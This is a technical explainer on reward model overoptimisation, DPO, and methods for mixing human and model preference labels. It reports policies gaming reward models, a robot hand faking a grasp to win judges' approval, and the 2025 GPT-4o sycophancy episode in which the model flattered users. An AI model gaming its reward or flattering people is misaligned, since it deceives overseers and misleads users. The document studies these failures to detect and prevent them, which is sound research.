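A reward model can match human judgements of ordinary outputs and still be a poor guide to the outputs it scores highest. An output can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, so a developer who keeps only the highest scorers keeps more overrated outputs than underrated ones. The model's errors are then positive on average among the selected outputs, even if they average zero over all outputs.

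### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is this quality plus an error, which has the same distribution and is independent of quality. Such a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If an output scores s, its expected quality is

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

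as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The two variances are equal here, so half of any score is error. The best of 16 outputs scores 2.50 on average, but its quality is only 1.25. A perfect scorer would have found an output with a quality of 1.77 among the same 16.

With errors of this kind, only half the apparent improvement is real, but the result never gets worse. The output that this reward model scores highest out of 100 has an average quality of 1.77, which a perfect reward model achieves with 16 samples.

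Now suppose another reward model measures quality perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 contains a glitch, unrelated to quality, that adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its score. This reward model ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly, so a test on 1,000 pairs would probably reveal about one mistake. The table gives the average quality of the output each scorer selects.

| Outputs sampled | Perfect scorer | Normal errors (75% accurate) | Rare glitches (99.9% accurate) |
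|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the glitch, and that output scores highest however bad it is. With 10,000 samples this is almost certain, so the developer would do about as well picking an output at random.

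### Thin and heavy tails

The two reward models differ in how quickly large errors become rare. Normal errors have thin tails. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) points out that fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above a normal mean are also more than five above it. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a fairly large error added to fairly high quality. If the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error and ordinary quality. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

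The usual safeguard, the KL penalty, also fails under heavy tails. Suppose training raises the frequency of an exploit that adds 10,000 points from one output in a million to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.006, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. The penalty is tiny because 99.9% of the outputs haven't changed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the original policy and being no better than it. If the errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty on divergence raises quality without limit. The proof does not show that training will find the bad policies.

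To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot looked roughly normal. One of the reward models gave ambiguous results on strings of random tokens. They also searched for text with an extremely high score, but the text they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a divergence of 13. This suggests that the errors had thin tails, though two reward models are a narrow sample.

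The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend. In an example from one comment on Thomas and Kwa's post, errors are large for mediocre outputs and zero for very good ones. All the errors have thin tails, yet nearly every output with an extreme score is mediocre, because a large error is much more likely than extreme quality. Making a reward model more accurate on the best outputs alone could therefore make selection worse. Another objection in the comments is that errors aren't noise at all, because a proxy that works in the setting it was designed for may be unrelated or even opposed to quality in other settings.

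### The scaling study of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Asking people would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters played their part. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the large "gold" one to measure the real improvement. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

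d(α − βd) for best-of-N

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. They proposed the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Both curves rise and then fall. Independent normal errors cannot produce the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long.

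Under the best-of-N formula, the improvement is completely lost at twice the distance where quality peaks, which is four times the divergence. If quality peaks at about 150 samples, losing all the improvement would take about 24 million, so best-of-N rarely gets that far. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because every step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

Quality peaked higher with larger reward models and more data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same data four times did not help, but four times as much new data did. A larger policy had less to gain, but its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping and did not improve quality at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training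 settings.

A recent study describes the effect of data more exactly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, using up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. Using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a straight line explained only 57%. They did not test the formula with human preferences or train any policies.

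### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Training directly on human labels has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tuned language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference, and the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted them well. When β let policies move far, they often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

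There is no separate reward model to exploit here, so the failure must have another cause. The loss constrains only the responses in the dataset, so a policy can satisfy it while moving probability to an answer nobody judged, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference pair, both answers in the pair became less likely and some answers outside the data became more likely.

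*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the fall in the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers likelihood displacement, and attributes it to the implicit reward not being normalised. The fall isn't always harmful. In the summarisation experiments, win rates improved at first as preferred answers became less likely, and got worse only after a certain point. A developer should monitor these probabilities but not stop training as soon as they drop.

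The developer can't rely on the usual training statistics either. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at classifying preference pairs was closely related to the quality of its summaries.

### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

The opposite failure is a reward model that ranks outputs correctly but trains the policy very slowly. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give answers A, B and C, which are best, second best and worst. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.2, which reverses B and C. In reinforcement learning, the push towards A is A's probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. This is 0.0033 for the accurate model and 0.2 for the other, so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards the best answer 60 times as strongly.

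How quickly the policy improves depends on the variance of the accurate model's scores on the policy's own outputs. Rescaling the scores would not help if the model already uses its full range on answers that this policy almost never gives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time.

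They tested this by tuning Pythia-2.8B with reinforcement learning, and treated the reward model ArmoRM as the true measure of quality. They put all the rewards on the same scale and compared several reward models, including an altered ArmoRM that kept the correct ranking but had smaller gaps between scores.

| Source of reward | Variance on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
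|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The altered ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first two passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than the original ArmoRM. After one pass, the correlation with the increase in true quality was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including one deliberately built to be bad for training, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

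Accuracy becomes more valuable as training continues. In longer runs, quality stopped rising sooner with the trained reward models and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also reached the same quality while moving the policy less from its starting point. For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that perfect accuracy is always optimal, because only the order of the scores affects which output is chosen. The same should apply to labels for ordinary DPO. A developer choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning should therefore check both its reward variance and its accuracy on the policy's outputs, while one who only needs labels can concentrate on accuracy.

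### Exposure by training method

A flaw can do more damage the more often the policy gets to exploit it. If a developer labels a fixed dataset of 232,000 images once, as for Syn-Pic, the glitch that appears in one output in 1,000 will be in about 232 of them, and those images will win nearly all their comparisons. The policy will learn from those mistakes, but the reward model cannot reward new ones. Ordinary DPO also gives a glitch worth 1,000 points no more weight than any other win. The remaining danger is that the policy drifts towards outputs outside the dataset, where no label corrects it.

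Mistakes can compound when the same reward model relabels outputs in every round. If each round of training multiplied the odds of a glitch by five, glitches would rise from 0.1% of outputs to 11% after three rounds and 76% after five. Continuous reinforcement learning repeats this process at every step. Because it uses the scores themselves, a single glitch can also outweigh many real improvements unless the developer limits extreme rewards.

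Rounds are much safer if people label the policy's latest outputs and the developer trains a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds

β d log k

to the final quality. With made-up values of α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 6, one round gives a quality of 1.70, two give 3.36 and four give 5.03. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail at some point because it promises unlimited improvement from ever shorter rounds. New rounds also leave the α term unchanged, so they don't recover what ordinary random errors waste.

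Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the developer wanted. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training of reasoning models amplifies reward hacking when online training follows. Best-of-N is the easiest method to undo because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged and the developer can sample fewer outputs.

### Converging styles and real photographs

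Over-optimising against a reward model can make pictures look alike, which is a problem even if each one looks good on its own. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Reward-based tuning with FlowGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the preference scores but made the pictures more uniform in style. The evidence is a plot of preference scores against a benchmark's stylisation score, and example pictures. The paper did not measure how much pictures generated from the same prompt differ, so the size of the effect is unclear.

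They argue that scorers trained on generated pictures pass on the biases of those pictures, and they propose using real photographs as the preferred examples. From 25,096 professional photographs, they kept the more colourful ones and had an older image model redraw the most eye-catching part of each, which usually made it worse. Each original and its redrawn version form a preference pair. They dropped pairs whose PickScores were too close and, from the rest, kept the 512 whose photographs scored highest. They first train the generator to make pictures more like the photographs, then apply Diffusion-DPO to the pairs.

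The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv3 is a scorer trained on human preferences, and DeQA measures technical picture quality.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Photographs, both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Photographs, first stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
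| Photographs, second stage only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Photographs, both stages, unfiltered | 20.88 | 6.91 | 3.94 |
| Popular AI pictures, both stages | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The method matched or beat a dataset more than a thousand times larger, but this is weak evidence about the value of human labels. Most of the improvement in HPSv3 came from the first stage, which imitates good photographs and doesn't use the pairs. Realism may not explain the improvement either, because popular AI-generated pictures from the website Civitai worked better than photographs on all three measures. Those pictures also reflected human choices, since users had selected them through engagement.

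The evaluation is also partly circular, because PickScore helped choose the training pairs and was also used to score the result. Without filtering, the PickScore gain falls from 0.39 to 0.23, well below Diffusion-DPO's 0.38. HPSv3 comes from the same paper as the collection of photographs, so it may be biased towards them. The DeQA result is more convincing because it hardly depends on the filtering.

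Human judges preferred the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the study was small, with 18 people comparing pictures from 60 prompts. The photograph-trained model beat Diffusion-DPO on 19 of the 30 prompts for anime and concept art, which is compatible with a true win rate between 46% and 78%.

Chen and colleagues also applied their method to a model already tuned with FlowGRPO. Its scores rose further, and they report more natural colours and less uniform styles. This second round of tuning may be the best use for real photographs, because the photographs are a fixed target that the policy can't change by exploiting a scorer's errors.

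### Drift in flow models

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow model, which makes a picture by moving random noise along a learned path. Preference training changes the path, which can then end in an output that no longer looks like a picture. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a root cause of reward hacking. The manifold is the set of pictures that the pretrained model can produce, which the paper uses as a stand-in for realistic ones.

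The first demonstration of the effect uses a curved surface in three dimensions, where points on two bumps count as preferred. After training with FlowDPO, the version of DPO for flow models, 92% of generated points were in the preferred regions when seen from above, but none were on the surface. This would have looked like a success if only preference had been measured. Raising β from 1 to 100 kept 88% of points on the surface but put only 43% in the preferred regions.

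This can happen because the loss rewards the model for predicting the preferred example well and the rejected one badly, and most of the many ways to predict something badly lead away from realistic pictures. Han and colleagues add a term that ties the model to the preferred examples. Their method, ThermoDPO-weighted, put 93% of points in the preferred regions and 92% on the surface.

They then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on image pairs chosen for how accurately the images rendered written text. They did not use GenEval or HPSv3 to choose the pairs.

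| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred pictures | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO improved the text but worsened nearly everything else, which is the pattern reward hacking would produce. A KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and plain fine-tuning on the preferred pictures gave the best scores on the two measures that training had not targeted. The pattern also depends on guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. The table uses guidance of 4.5, but at 2.0 FlowDPO raised HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18 and lowered GenEval only slightly.

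The experiments support drift as one cause of reward hacking, but not as the only one. According to the theorem, a training step leaves the manifold if it moves an output in a direction that points off it, but the theorem does not establish how often that happens. Han and colleagues did not measure the distance from the manifold for real pictures, and they accept that leaving it can be an improvement when the original model is weak. Drift is easy to notice when the reward is a score for text accuracy, because that score ignores the rest of the picture. With a scorer such as PickScore, which rates the whole picture, drift may raise the score and go undetected.

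### Circular evaluation

A policy trained on a scorer's labels will usually do well when the same scorer grades it. In the first best-of-16 example, the improvement measured by that scorer would be 2.50, twice the real one. A different scorer gives an accurate result only if its errors differ from those of the first.

| Evaluator of the best-of-16 outputs | Reported improvement | True improvement |
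|---|---|---|
| The scorer that selected them | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Another scorer whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| A scorer with unrelated errors | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Evaluating with a different scorer is therefore not enough, because two scorers can share errors if they were trained on the same human labels, started from the same pretrained network or saw the same kinds of output. For example, PickScore results are doubtful evidence about any policy trained on Pick-a-Pic, even one trained directly on the human labels, because PickScore was trained on those labels too.

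A developer can test whether two scorers share errors by running both on a few hundred human-labelled pairs. If each scorer is wrong on 25% of the pairs and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same pair about 6% of the time. If this happens on 15% of pairs, their errors are probably related. Pairs on which people disagree also raise this figure, so the developer should use only pairs on which several annotators agreed.

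### When people's approval is the flawed measure

Gao and colleagues note that their study covers only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, not the one between the labels and what people really want. They cite an early experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, and the judges watching through a camera approved. A reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour.

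OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. That May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

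The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from real users judging real answers, so the signal was as direct as human feedback usually gets. A reward that matched those ratings more closely would not have helped. OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as a circular evaluation, because they also relied partly on user approval, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

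This case weakens the argument that human labels are a safe alternative to a reward model. It doesn't show that the two are equally risky, because OpenAI had combined several signals and did not publish an experiment isolating the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The same person can also judge an answer in different ways. A user may enjoy praise for a business plan but say no when asked whether the advice was sound.

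### A protocol for catching it

The developer should choose the evaluators before training starts. At least one automated evaluator should differ from the scorers that provide the labels in both training data and base network, and it should not be used to filter the data. Where possible, another should check something specific, such as whether a picture contains the requested objects. The test prompts should be new, and some should target known weaknesses, for example by asking a chatbot to assess a bad idea that the user is proud of.

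The developer should save checkpoints early and often during training, because DPO can peak within the first quarter of a pass through the data. The useful measurements at each checkpoint are the training score, the held-out scores, the KL divergence from the starting policy and the diversity of the outputs. KL divergence is suitable for following one run, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement.

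To measure diversity, the developer can generate eight outputs for each of 100 prompts and use a separate network to calculate how different they are. Differences between outputs for the same prompt show whether the policy keeps giving the same answer, and differences across prompts show whether all its outputs are taking on one style. For text, it is also useful to track length and stock phrases. Some loss of diversity is harmless. For example, a policy that stops drawing mangled hands also draws less varied hands. If diversity falls and the training score is the only score that rises, the developer should look at the outputs.

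The main check is a blind comparison of outputs from the tuned and original policies, shown in random order to people who did not label the training data. With one judgement per prompt and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points for 60 prompts, 6 points for 300 and 3 points for 1,000. Several votes on the same prompt are not independent, so extra voters narrow the margin less than extra prompts do. For a chatbot, judges should also answer a question other than which response they like, such as which gives better advice.

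A simple stopping rule is to end training when the held-out score has failed to improve at two checkpoints in a row while the training score is still rising, and then use the checkpoint with the best held-out score. As a rough guide to how far a run should go, Aouad and colleagues recommend that the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify raising the limit by about 2.3. The starting limit has to be found by experiment, because it depends on how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

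Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured score favours checkpoints with lucky measurement errors. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points, the winner will look, on average, about three points better than it is. The developer should therefore run the final human comparison on prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

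## Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A developer who can afford a few thousand human labels can combine them with model labels. The human labels can correct the labelling model's average error, replace its labels on the hardest pairs, or serve as examples for it to follow.

Some human labels are necessary because an LLM judge's choices alone cannot reveal its bias. If the judge prefers answers with bullet points 70% of the time, those answers may be better, or the judge may just favour bullet points. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that no number of the judge's comparisons can separate these two explanations without an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test.

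Pooling human and model labels doesn't remove the model's bias. For example, a dataset might contain 1,250 human labels and 3,750 model labels, each comparing a photorealistic picture with a stylised one. If people choose the photorealistic picture 70% of the time but the model gives it a 20% chance of being chosen, its average across the pooled labels is 32.5%, and the policy learns to make stylised pictures.

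### Correcting the average error

DeDPO, the method in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, uses the human labels to measure the model's error and subtract it. It trains on model labels for every pair, then adds a correction on the pairs that people also labelled:

loss = average of ℓ(m) over all pairs + average of [ℓ(z) − ℓ(m)] over human-labelled pairs

Here ℓ is the DPO loss for a pair, m is the model's label and z is the human label. If the developer drew the human-labelled pairs at random, the average of ℓ(m) over them should equal its average over all pairs, apart from chance. The two ℓ(m) terms then cancel and leave the average of ℓ(z), so the result is an unbiased estimate of the loss that human labels would give, however bad the model's labels are. This fails if people labelled only unusual pairs, because the correction would then measure the model's error on those pairs alone.

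The DPO loss is linear in the label, so the terms combine into ordinary DPO with a new target. A pair without a human label keeps m as its target. A pair with one gets

target = m + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (z − m)

With 1,250 human-labelled pairs out of 5,000, the correction factor is 4. If the model gives the photorealistic picture a probability of 0.2 and a person chose it, z is 1 and the target is 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4. If the person chose the other picture, the target is 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.6. Neither target can be a probability, but the average over all pairs is correct. People choose the photorealistic picture 70% of the time, so the average target on human-labelled pairs is 0.7 × 3.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.2. For each of those pairs there are three others with a target of 0.2, so the average over all pairs is (2.2 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.7.

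The drawback is variance. At the start of training, an ordinary human label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 on the reward gap between two pictures, while a target of 3.4 produces one of magnitude 2.9. That magnitude never falls below 2.4, even after the policy has learned the pair, so one careless label can do a lot of damage.

The table shows how much the 3,750 model labels help if a developer uses the same weights to estimate a simple average, such as how often people prefer the left-hand picture. The figures are based on a true average of about half and a model that errs equally often in each direction.

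| How often model labels match human ones | Number of human labels the combination is worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 710 |
| 75% | 1,250 |
| 83% | 1,640 |
| 93% | 2,720 |
| 100% | 5,000 |

Below 75%, the combination is worse than the 1,250 human labels alone.

The researchers used a correction factor of 2. This did not weaken the overall correction, because they filled half of each training batch with human-labelled pairs, which made up only a quarter of the dataset. Each human-labelled pair therefore came up twice as often and needed half the factor. In the example, this lowers the target from 3.4 to 1.8. Smaller, more frequent corrections make training steadier, but they still depend on the same 1,250 human labels, each of which came up about 50 times in the runs with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

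The labelling model also must not have been trained on the human labels used in the correction. If it has, it may reproduce them, making z − m close to zero, and the correction will then miss the model's errors on other pairs. For example, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic would be a poor choice for labelling the rest of Pick-a-Pic.

### How well DeDPO worked

The researchers took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and 5,000 from HPDv2, another dataset of human preferences between pictures. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs from each and had Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, label the rest. Its labels matched the human ones about 83% of the time on Pick-a-Pic and 93% on HPDv2. The table gives the average PickScore of the tuned models' pictures.

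| Labels | Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | HPDv2, SD 1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, mixed naively | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| The same labels with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

The correction added about 0.2 on Pick-a-Pic but only 0.02 or 0.03 on HPDv2, where the model's labels had fewer errors to remove. HPDv2 also left less room for improvement, since using 5,000 human labels gave scores little or no better than using 1,250.

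These scores are partly circular, because the researchers used PickScore both to select the 5,000 pairs from each dataset and to grade the results. Every method used the same pairs, so the selection doesn't obviously favour DeDPO. But when the researchers repeated the Pick-a-Pic experiment with randomly chosen pairs, DeDPO's advantage over naive mixing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.20 to 0.06. It still had a clear advantage on ImageReward, producing the top-scoring picture for 28.7% of prompts, compared with 23.1% for naive mixing.

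The human evaluation is more convincing. About 20 people compared roughly 800 pairs of pictures without knowing which method had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO to naive mixing 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall, with no clear difference in prompt following. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO 54.0% of the time overall. By their judgement, DeDPO achieved about half the benefit of having four times as many human labels.

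Another experiment shows that DeDPO can do worse than using the human labels alone when the model labels are too noisy. The researchers flipped model labels at random until only half of them matched the human ones. On Pick-a-Pic with Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO then scored 21.65, compared with 21.76 for the human labels alone and 21.56 for naive mixing. Oddly, labels from CLIP, an older image-and-text network, also matched only half the time but worked nearly as well as Qwen's. CLIP's labels may have been probabilities close to 50%, which would have added little noise, but this is a guess.

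For language models, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to DPO and IPO. It also uses weights to adjust for human-labelled responses that came from a different model.

### How many human labels a correction can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt studied the limits of such corrections when they are used to measure a model's accuracy. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

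For example, suppose a model and a judge each get 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of each other. They disagree on about 2% of the questions, and the judge is wrong in half of those cases, so a disagreement doesn't show which one made the mistake. The best possible correction would reduce the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to 510. If both error rates were 10%, it would reduce the number only to 610.

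The factor of two doesn't carry over to training, because the proof concerns the accuracy of a single measurement. A policy can improve with slightly biased labels as long as they are usually correct. The judge may also be much better than the policy it is training.

A similar limit does apply to training methods that insist on being unbiased. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the variance of an unbiased correction has a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels, and that extra model labels cannot lower it unless they are almost perfectly correlated with the human ones. For the simple average in the earlier example, if model labels match human ones with probability a, an unlimited supply of them makes each human label worth at most

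1 / [4a(1 − a)]

labels. This is 1.8 when a is 83% and 3.8 when it is 93%. Where opinion is divided the saving is small even with a perfect proxy. If every pair splits 70–30, a is at most 70%, so each human label is worth 1.19, and 1,000 labels fall to 840.

Frankel and colleagues get below this floor by accepting some bias. Their method applies only a fraction of the correction, which ideally is

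B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the model labels' average error and S/n is the floor. Suppose the model overstates a share by five percentage points and matches human labels 83% of the time, which makes S about 0.14. With 50 human labels, the best fraction is 47%, because the correction itself is so uncertain. With 1,250 it is 96%. The program has to estimate these quantities during training, since nobody knows them in advance.

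They report better results than earlier correction methods when training reward models and policies with few trusted labels. But their largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, so it provides little evidence about correcting a model towards human opinion.

### Sending the hardest pairs to people

When people label a random sample, most of their labels go to pairs the model got right. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) direct human labelling towards likely mistakes instead. They first label every pair with GPT-4o and train a reward model on those labels. If the reward model scores the response GPT-4o chose much higher than the other, the label is probably right. If it scores that response much lower, the label is probably wrong, and the program flips it. People label the doubtful pairs whose score difference is just above the cutoff for flipping. The next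 reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable. After a few rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, it reached 88.0% with human labels on 7%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train policies on the relabelled data. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred these policies' responses to those of the starting model.

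| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People, for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat a fully human-labelled dataset that included the same human labels, probably because the reward model removed some of their noise. But the HH-RLHF accuracies are suspiciously high, because even a perfect proxy could match only about 75% of that dataset's individual labels. The labels that the researchers treated as human must therefore have been more consistent than the original ones, so RLTHF may work less well on ordinary human labels.

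It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs. Without repeating the human labels to give them more weight or filtering out unreliable GPT-4o labels, five rounds of targeted human labelling barely improved accuracy on HH-RLHF (75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels). The full method reached 87.7%. A fair test of targeting would use the same repetition and filtering with human labels on randomly chosen pairs.

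*Hybrid Preferences* routes pairs to people or models by predicting which mix of labels will work best, rather than by searching for doubtful labels. It trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and model labels, then chooses the mix with the highest predicted performance. The chosen mixes trained better reward models than human or model labels alone. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns gained the most from human labels. The drawback is that the predictor has to learn from pairs that already have both kinds of label.

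Targeting can miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favours the longer response, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same bias and strongly agree with the labels that bias made wrong. In RLTHF, people check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch only major misalignment. A larger random sample would reveal the bias, and a correction like DeDPO's could then remove it.

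Targeted labels also give a biased estimate of the model's accuracy. If a judge is correct on 50% of the doubtful pairs, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 90% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 86%, but a developer who checked only the doubtful pairs would measure 50%. One solution is to choose pairs at random but with unequal probabilities, then divide each correction by its pair's probability of selection. The correction for a hard pair with a 50% chance of human labelling would be multiplied by 2, and the correction for an easy pair with a 5% chance would be multiplied by 20. The theory behind DeDPO allows for this, but the large multipliers on easy pairs add variance.

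### Using human labels as examples

Human labels can also teach a model to label better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train reward models. People first checked a small "gold" set, using search engines and language models if they wished but making the final decision themselves. A group of language models then labelled more pairs, and each prompt included up to eight similar pairs from the gold set with their human labels. After each round, the program searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model had got wrong.

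In the second stage, reward models and language models checked tens of millions of existing labels without further human work. One of the reward models was trained only on human-verified pairs, and a label was kept only if that model agreed with it.

To test the labelling methods, the researchers used each one to relabel the gold set.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
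| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |

Both columns measure agreement with the original human labels in the gold set. Objective pairs, such as those about questions of fact or working code, have an uncontroversial answer, while subjective pairs are open to dispute. The 84% therefore measures how often the guided models matched fewer than 20 trained annotators, who followed written guidelines and had discarded the pairs they could not decide. It doesn't measure how well the models predict the public's taste. People without tools were at a disadvantage because the original annotators had used tools, and the examples in the prompt came from the set the models were trying to match. Guided models can therefore apply a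 small team's standards consistently, which is useful if annotators are extending the designers' judgement, but not if the labels should represent a population.

Human labelling helped more when annotators had more guidance and tools. In a separate test, it raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also saw notes on what a good response needed, and by 3.2 points with the full procedure and tools. Labels from language models without human guidance added only 0.1 points, which could be chance.

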